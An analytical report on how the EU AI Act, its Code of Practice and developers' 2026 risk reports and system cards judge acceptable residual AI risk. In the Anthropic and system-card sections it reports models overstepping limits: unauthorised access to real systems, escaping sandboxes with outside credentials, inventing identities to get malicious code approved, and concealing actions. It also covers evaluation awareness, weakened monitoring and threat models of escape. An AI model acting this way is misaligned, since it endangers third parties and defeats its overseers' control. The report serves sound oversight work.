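On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the bodies drafting the EU's AI standards work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

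### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so Article 9 would suit it badly. The Act instead requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, describes a way to do this. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

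A company that follows the chapter goes through these steps.

1. It defines tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and justifies that use. These are its acceptance criteria.
3. It applies the criteria with a safety margin. The margin allows for gains in capability after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that people get round.
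4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it, and assesses the risks again.
5. It gives the Commission's AI Office a model report. The report justifies the decision, describes the safety margin, explains who influenced the decision, and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

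The Code requires more about uncertainty than Article 9 does. The company has to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. When setting the safety margin, it should allow for limits in its own assessments, for example by considering how accurate similar assessments have been. Ord and colleagues similarly used retracted papers to estimate how often analyses are flawed. The list of conditions that would undo the justification, like the indicators in UL 4600, commits the company in advance to what would count against its case.

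Under the Code, a risk estimate can be a probability distribution or just a single word such as "moderate". The AI Office receives the full report, while the public gets a summary only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, because according to the Commission's FAQ only harmonised standards do that.

### Biological risk in OpenAI's framework

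OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) publicly summarizes the framework the company keeps under the Code and also serves as its framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI treats a risk as systemic if it is a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For CBRN weapons, OpenAI defines three tiers and concentrates on biological and chemical threats.

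- At Tier 1, the model gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts.
- At Tier 2, the model gives novices with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
- At Tier 3, the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

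Tier 2 is stricter than it may look because its baseline is fixed at 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. If OpenAI instead compared its model with whatever else was on the market, the added risk would shrink each time a competitor released a more helpful model, even as the total danger grew.

To decide whether a new model has reached Tier 2, OpenAI first runs tests that are easy to repeat, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a new tier. A low score can help rule out Tier 2, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, because the tests measure only a proxy for helping a real novice. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to misuse the model and tests by outside organisations, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

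As one example of a safety margin, OpenAI has treated a model as having reached a new tier when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better tools and prompting methods may later get more out of the same model.

If the model might be at Tier 2, OpenAI adds safeguards and then assesses the residual risk, considering the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it enough. Otherwise, OpenAI may deploy the model, and it records its justification and the conditions under which that justification may fail.

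The framework's weak point is that it never defines "acceptable levels". The tiers are fairly concrete, but they describe what a model can do, while the decision to release depends on what people can get out of it once the safeguards are on. An outsider could check whether OpenAI put a model in a sensible tier, but the framework gives no test for whether the safeguards are good enough. A testable criterion might be that ten specialists, working 200 hours each, fail to extract a complete weapon-making procedure from the protected model. OpenAI may give the AI Office a criterion like this in the unpublished version.

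OpenAI gives even less detail on other risks. It lists no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory, although manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks and the Code lets companies replace tiers with another kind of criterion only for risks outside those four. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI states that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, which is a useful exclusion to disclose.

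An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to accept the risk, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, oversee it. The risk therefore has the kind of owner that Feakins and colleagues wanted, though the owner is a company with a board, not a named individual.

For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the model report. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. OpenAI also commits to a new assessment and an appropriate update whenever it has reason to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. This second rule is more important because a new jailbreak can raise the residual risk without changing the model's capabilities.

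### NIST and ISO

The main American counterpart is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In the framework's item on residual risk, MANAGE 1.4, NIST asks organisations only to document the residual risks to those who acquire a system and to its end users. In other items it asks them to determine their own risk tolerance and decide whether to go ahead with a system, but it prescribes no level of tolerance.

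MANAGE 1.4 does not mention people who neither buy nor use a system, such as job applicants ranked by a hiring tool. It also defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. Read literally, this definition would exclude the part of a risk that remains after a safeguard has reduced it, which is most of what Guide 51 means by the term.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, covers an organisation's overall management of its AI work, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. It requires designated managers to approve the acceptance of residual risks. A certificate is therefore evidence that the organisation has a process for accepting risk, but gives little indication of how much risk it accepted. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI, so it starts from risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas prEN 18228 expressly excludes risks that organisations face.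 The Commission's FAQ notes that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, which is why the Commission asked for a new standard.

| Document | Who sets the acceptance criterion | Who accepts the residual risk | Who receives the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The provider | Authorities, and notified bodies where they are involved |
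| Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | The AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases |
| NIST framework | The organisation | The organisation | Whoever the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | Its designated managers | Certification auditors, if it seeks a certificate |

### Whether regulators can check the judgement

In every row of the table, the company sets the criterion and decides whether it has met it. Critics can fairly object that a company will rarely conclude that it has failed, especially when failing means giving up revenue. Defenders of the Act can reply that regulators can review both the criterion and the decision.

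Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can demand the technical documentation for a high-risk system, and they can order the provider to correct or withdraw a system that presents a risk even if it complies with the Act. For general-purpose models, the Commission can evaluate a model, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expects a regulator to read its reasoning has some incentive to choose a criterion for acceptable risk that it can defend.

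However, most of this review happens late. For most systems in Annex III, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to examine its judgement before the system goes on sale. Medical device manufacturers also set their own criteria under ISO 14971, but a notified body examines the riskier devices before patients use them. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the model report at about the time of release. Work to set up national governance and conformity assessment is also behind schedule, and the European Parliament and Council cited these delays as another reason for the 2026 amendments.

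Even a prompt and well-staffed authority would need something to compare the provider's judgement with. It could show fairly easily that a provider wrote its criterion after seeing the test results, ignored a known hazard, or tested on the wrong population. It would have much more trouble showing that an 8 percent rate of wrongful rejections is unacceptable, because neither the Act nor the draft standard contains a figure. This could become harder if prEN 18228 is harmonised, because a provider that followed it properly would have chosen its own limit by an approved method and would have the presumption of conformity.

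The regulator's best argument would probably rest on the state of the art, which the draft standard requires providers to take into account. If competing tools wrongly reject 5 percent of qualified applicants, a provider that allows 8 percent would need to explain why. An authority that holds the files of ten hiring tools can make that comparison. The comparison is much harder for frontier models, because there are only a few developers and each writes its tiers in its own words. Customers and researchers could also compare hiring tools if providers had to publish their acceptance criteria, but Article 13 does not require it.

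## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic publishes much of the reasoning that a European regulator would otherwise have to ask for. Since February 2026 it has released risk reports in addition to the system card that comes with each major model. While a system card mostly describes what one model can do, a risk report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it runs only internally, and their safeguards, and gives an overall rating for each danger. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules on catastrophic risk that it set for itself.

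The first two reports came out in February and August 2026. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment and decided that one of its February ratings had been too low from the start.

### The ratings of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 rates four catastrophic dangers. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It did not adopt a legal threshold such as the one in California's SB 53, which counts the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, so the ratings may not cover a disaster of that size.

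| Danger | What Anthropic fears | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models (renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August) | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low but not negligible" | Low |
| Automated research | AI speeds up science so much that it upsets the balance of power, or does so while pursuing dangerous goals | "Very low" | Low, with less confidence |
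| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups obtain such weapons with a model's help | "Very low but not negligible" | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The August column draws on a blog post about the later report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The phrase "not negligible" goes back to a pilot report in which Anthropic's Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

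Anthropic attached no numbers to these words and used them inconsistently. For automated research, it wrote "very low" in the summary table but "low" in the chapter itself. The blog post describes this rating as staying at "low" in August, but the two summary tables show an increase.

Anthropic was more specific about the severity of sabotage, giving priority to cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2 percent to 3 percent. It judged serious harm very unlikely if people closely reviewed all of a model's work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems.

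### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic assesses both the marginal and the absolute risk of each danger. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Anthropic defines absolute risk as the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

A developer with weak safeguards can pose a high absolute risk but a low marginal risk if its rivals' safeguards are also weak. If five developers offer equally capable models and four have weak safeguards, anyone the fifth turns away can go to one of the others, so the fifth adds little danger even if its own safeguards are poor. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy calls for candour about this case, in which a model poses real danger but adds little to what is already there.

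Absolute risk in this sense is hypothetical. If Anthropic's rivals are less careful than Anthropic, the industry's actual risk is higher than the absolute risk described in Anthropic's reports.

After rating all four risks as low or lower, Anthropic concluded in February that its development and release of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it named was staying in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI and showing that safety practices are practical. Anthropic therefore weighed the risk to everyone against the benefit of its own continued work at the frontier. That benefit is much harder to measure than the medical benefit a device manufacturer can cite under ISO 14971, and the company has an obvious interest in rating it highly.

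### How METR checked "very low"

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research. Anthropic's tests of research ability had mostly stopped being informative because its models now scored near the maximum, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out Anthropic's case in four steps.

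1. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of modest improvements to its tools.
2. It therefore could not fully automate AI research.
3. Automation in AI research serves as an early sign of automation in other sciences, so the model could not automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

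The survey was the main support for step 1. Its lowest answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents would have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 45 percent. A larger survey with the same options would have had the same problem. The earlier rule that *n* clean tests put the failure rate below 3/*n* does not help, because the responses were opinions about one question from colleagues at one company, not separate tests.

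Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not message staff who had misread the question and answered "unlikely", so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

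The survey's wording was also slanted towards reassurance. Staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the next capability level in or out, and the label on the main table described the abilities in question as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, because it had found accurate answers of this kind hard to get in its own randomised trials of AI and programmers' productivity.

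METR also objected to the later steps. A model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction would not have fully automated research, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously, and with it the danger Anthropic described. METR thought step 3 was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a risky science. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion. It recommended adding an option such as "under 1 percent", surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and tracking other measures, such as spending on AI research.

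### The terms of METR's access

METR's review ran from 6 March to 8 May 2026. Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished document with further evidence, and the team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review, but it redacted nothing. Anthropic could also veto publication. METR describes this as part of a pilot and wants to limit future checks to redactions.

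A developer's veto over publication weakens any favourable review, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. This is less of a worry here because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had come out. Anthropic also allowed publication of a review that called its evidence "inadequate". METR published two versions of its review, one of the chapter as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first.

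METR's review expressly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by the time METR finished. The favourable evidence from public use is also available only for models that the public has already used. METR had relied on the same kind of evidence in March, when it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents. A clean record can confirm a low rating some time after release, but it cannot help a developer decide whether to release a model. Nor can it help assess a model that the developer keeps to itself, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in August.

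### Why misalignment rose to "low"

Before August, Anthropic reported more risk but kept the same label. In April, it rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low, "but higher than for" earlier models. Anthropic had seen the model take unwanted actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of it had in rare cases tried to conceal such actions. In June, Anthropic kept the "very low" rating for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, but noted that Fable's general release created new ways for harm to happen.

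Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026, published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July. It raised the rating to "low" because of incidents that became public between those dates. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during cybersecurity tests, because of a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards.

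The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given models internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, again without the usual safeguards. According to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to persuade a developer on a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The institute's security team contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

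Anthropic published its report before it had examined the institute's transcripts. The company wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had chosen "low" because the incidents made it less certain.

In the formula for unmodelled risk, this change affects P(not A), the chance that the analysis is flawed. Anthropic did not change P(X | A), the risk if its analysis is sound. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the analysis is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. If the chance of a flaw rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, the total risk rises from about 11 in 100,000 to about 51 in 100,000, even though the analysis itself has not changed. A test incident can justify such an increase even when it harms nobody, because it shows that the model does things the analysts had considered unlikely.

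### The argument behind the rating

The August argument for low misalignment risk is much more explicit than the February survey. Anthropic sorted misalignment into kinds by whether it already knows of the problem and whether the problem appears across many situations or only a few. For each kind, it multiplied the probability that the problem occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop.

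This structure is sensible, but Anthropic used words instead of numbers. It called unknown, severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment and safeguards that prevent 60 percent of the harm, the expected harm is 0.4 percent of the possible harm. If they mean 5 percent and 50 percent, it is 2.5 percent, about six times as much.

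In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the claims one by one and found several weaker than he had expected. One of his objections is that the factors depend on each other, because misalignment that is widespread and still unknown must have got past Anthropic's checks, and safeguards that missed it are unlikely to stop the harm.

Mowshowitz also rejected the claim that corresponds most closely to P(not A), headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic lists eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting safety research or escaping the company's control, and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz replied that doing well on a list of known threats is little evidence about unexpected ones, much as a student who has seen the exam questions in advance proves little by answering them. He pointed out that Anthropic found its three cybersecurity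 incidents only in a large retrospective review, which it began after problems at OpenAI. Members of Congress later asked Anthropic which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones, according to a letter from the office of Texas congressman Greg Casar.

The statement that the arguments probably still support "very low" has a simpler problem. One of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in a model, is "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if the words have fixed meanings, the overall risk is at least "low". Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call it "medium".

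### Eleven months without the filters

The other revision in August concerned known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations could notice that the classifiers were off.

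After discovering the problem, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had written. The Next Web reports that the screening flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

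This is reassuring about the 62. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 clean transcripts are still consistent with up to about 10 percent of the test transcripts being concerning, or nearly 40. The result for the other 133 million exchanges depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated contact. But the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, which weakens that argument.

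In February, while the gap was open, Anthropic rated this danger "very low but not negligible". It now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has revised the February rating to "low".

The revision is unusual because it estimates the other half of the formula, the risk if there is a flaw. An analyst normally has to guess both this and the chance of a flaw. For February, Anthropic knows that there was a flaw, so the total risk for that period is P(X | not A), the risk given this particular gap, which Anthropic estimates as "low". If that estimate is right, a large failure of one safeguard did not lead to a large risk.

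For the future, the more important effect is on the chance of other flaws. Closing the gap removed one, but The Next Web reports that the discovery made Anthropic think it more likely that other problems of the same kind remain hidden. The August report contains two more cases that support this conclusion:

- Anthropic meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. Someone had misconfigured the filters, and for several generations of models nobody noticed that they were not removing the transcripts.
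- Anthropic repeatedly found that its training process had exposed a model's written reasoning to the system that scores its answers, in 0.2 percent of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost every source of the problem.

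The February report has four chapters. Within six months of its publication, METR had judged the evidence in one inadequate, and Anthropic had found a false assumption in another. Four chapters are too few to estimate an error rate, but these problems are a reason not to assume that the chance of error in this kind of document is as low as 1 in 100, the top of the range that Ord and colleagues estimated from retracted papers.

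### A review by the model itself

Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review its draft chapter on misalignment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The company asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what it knew. The review took 24 minutes. It first notes the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess an assessment of Claude models, then calls the chapter candid and largely faithful.

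The published review contains three criticisms. One part of the chapter was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The chapter also relied on a method of keeping material out of the training data, and that method had failed repeatedly. Finally, Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

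The review's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, because Anthropic's staff could check the criticisms against the company's records and accepted them. A misaligned model would have a reason to call the chapter faithful, and a well-behaved one may share its developers' blind spots. The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating, which readers could not have learned from the rating itself.

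### The ratings up to November

The misalignment rating has not changed since August. Anthropic rated the risk "low rather than very low" in the 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and repeated the August explanation. The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published on 22 September, and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Over the same period, Anthropic's models became much less likely in tests to use files or credentials from outside their sandbox, but the rating did not change. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1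 percent.

There is good reason to be cautious about that improvement. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and acts on that belief. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that these signs appeared in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can say how much of the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent would carry over to real use.

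### Ratings without thresholds

Mowshowitz criticized the August ratings, saying that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so choosing between them becomes a matter of feel. In November he called the process "a function of vibes", in which Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. He added that most of the resulting decisions were good.

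The November assessment of biology illustrates his complaint. Expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The assessment did not state what value on either measure would have put the model over the next biological threshold.

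Anthropic had also changed the threshold. It used to be the point at which a model could "significantly help" people trying to create new weapons, and is now the point at which a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic said its models might already give people trying to create such weapons significant help, but did not meet the new definition. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a company that rewrites its criterion as its models approach the old one loses most of the benefit of having set it in advance. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but he thinks Anthropic does it too readily.

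According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given hostile group attempts to develop a new biological weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the chance would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports.

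That range is for the catastrophe, not Claude's contribution to it, but it gives some idea of what "low" can mean. Anthropic notes that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects a new weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At the high end of the range, 1 in 50 per decade is 0.2 percent a year, so the expected damage would be about twice that in Anthropic's example. If AI models accounted for only a hundredth of it, their share would still be billions of dollars a year. Mowshowitz also thinks some of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that a large country would try.

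Automated research has the clearest criterion, and its rating is the hardest to defend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident in August than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. By then Anthropic had added a harder test, built from technical problems its staff had solved. Mythos 5 correctly diagnosed 50.3 percent of them, and Model 2, the unreleased internal model, diagnosed 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The test improves on the survey because it gives a numerical score and an estimated threshold to compare it with.

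The policy's threshold, however, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected strongly to Anthropic's decision. The 1.9 estimate is below 2, but a company that kept a safety margin like the one the EU's Code of Practice describes would consider the threshold reached because the range extends to 3.

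### The case for publishing them anyway

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the labels the "least interesting" content in the document and recommends the accounts of incidents instead, because they are specific claims that could turn out to be false. But the labels and the accounts are connected. Anthropic could correct its February rating only because it had published one, and the correction gives readers some evidence of how far to trust the next rating.

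Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures that nobody had forced it to reveal. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, since he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. Anthropic says it publishes failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Readers who compare companies by the number of failures they admit would therefore rank Anthropic below competitors that may have the same problems without having looked for them.

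Anthropic's disclosure of failures is less reassuring if it is selective. The company describes the failures in the August report as a representative sample, and at least one important incident is missing from the public version. An outsider with access to the full record could check whether the sample is fair. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can now request an external review of a risk report, but did not request one for the August report.

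## System cards from OpenAI, Google, xAI and NVIDIA

Other developers also publish verdicts on residual risk, each in its own wording. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models released in July, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the more capable model that followed in September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the company's newest large model. xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, though it had a newer model, Grok 4.7, by October. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the general risk-scoring method of NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes open models.

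| Developer | Words of the verdict | Unit | What the developer fixed beforehand | Untested risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks (GPT-5.6) | Capability thresholds; bad outputs per 100,000 turns; flags per task | The capability thresholds | States that a clean test does not show the model will respect every restriction |
| Google | Red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" (Argon) | Capability levels | The capability levels | Lists key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control |
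| xAI | Not "significantly more risk than prior generations of models" | Share of test cases that fail, from 0 to 1 | No pass mark in the card | Does not rule out that the model recognises tests without mentioning it |
| NVIDIA | A score for residual risk, 5 in the published example | Points from 1 to 64 for each hazard | Who has to approve the model | Stress tests for "speculative risks" |

### Who set the limit, and when

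OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy on severe risks, sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must meet the same condition during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, and notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

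In July OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and wrote that its safeguards were in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". This conclusion repeats the rule's wording and, like "acceptable levels" in the Frontier Governance Framework, does not specify what result would have failed to meet it.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It is much less specific about how far it will let one of its main safeguards weaken. OpenAI uses other AI models to monitor what Astra does and what it writes while reasoning, and it found that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest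 of the July models. It wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is well aligned. It did not give the limit there, but promised to share more about its approach in the coming months.

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels, the points at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The policy that accompanied their post, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), made the levels part of the company's "risk acceptance criteria" but set no such criteria for misalignment. The next version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April, about six months before the Argon report, and added a second set of "tracked"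 levels. The Argon report assesses loss of control against both sets. Google therefore set its capability levels in advance and filled part of the gap on misalignment.

An independent critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but objects that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. It also notes that Google does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The choice between the two words can decide which rule applies.

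Google wrote in Argon's model card that the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds". The phrase implies that thresholds had been set, but readers cannot judge them just from knowing that the model met them. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found the phrase unsettling. He also reports that Google, in its summary of its frontier safety assessment, could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. The case for release then depends on the safeguards, which Google describes as inexactly as OpenAI does.

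xAI compares each new model with its predecessors. With safeguards, xAI views Grok 4.20 "to not pose significantly more risk than prior generations of models". This is a statement of marginal risk, with the company's own earlier products as the baseline, so it gives no information about whether those products were safe enough. It also allows the total to creep upwards. If a developer regards a 10 percent increase as insignificant and each model uses up that allowance, the risk more than doubles after eight generations.

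One of xAI's results is hard to reconcile with the verdict. In an automated audit, xAI measured how often its models cooperated with misuse when the system prompt, the instructions that a business customer writes, encouraged it. The rate rose from 0.16 for Grok 4 to 0.20 for Grok 4.1 and 0.32 for Grok 4.20. xAI attributes the increase to the model getting better at following system prompts. Several other results improved, and xAI may have considered them all together and found no overall increase, but the card does not show that analysis.

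NVIDIA decides in advance who must approve a product. Simkin and colleagues sort models into five categories by intended use, capabilities and how independently they act. For the highest category, which includes frontier models, an independent committee such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee must approve a detailed risk assessment. A business unit leader approves the next category down, and engineering teams document the rest themselves. Assigning approvers this way resembles naming a "risk owner" in a safety case. It identifies who is accountable but doesn't limit the risk they may accept. In August 2025 NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models, which it defines as models more advanced than any in existence. A model that only equalled the best would fall outside that definition, though its broad abilities could still put it in the highest category.

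### What the numbers count

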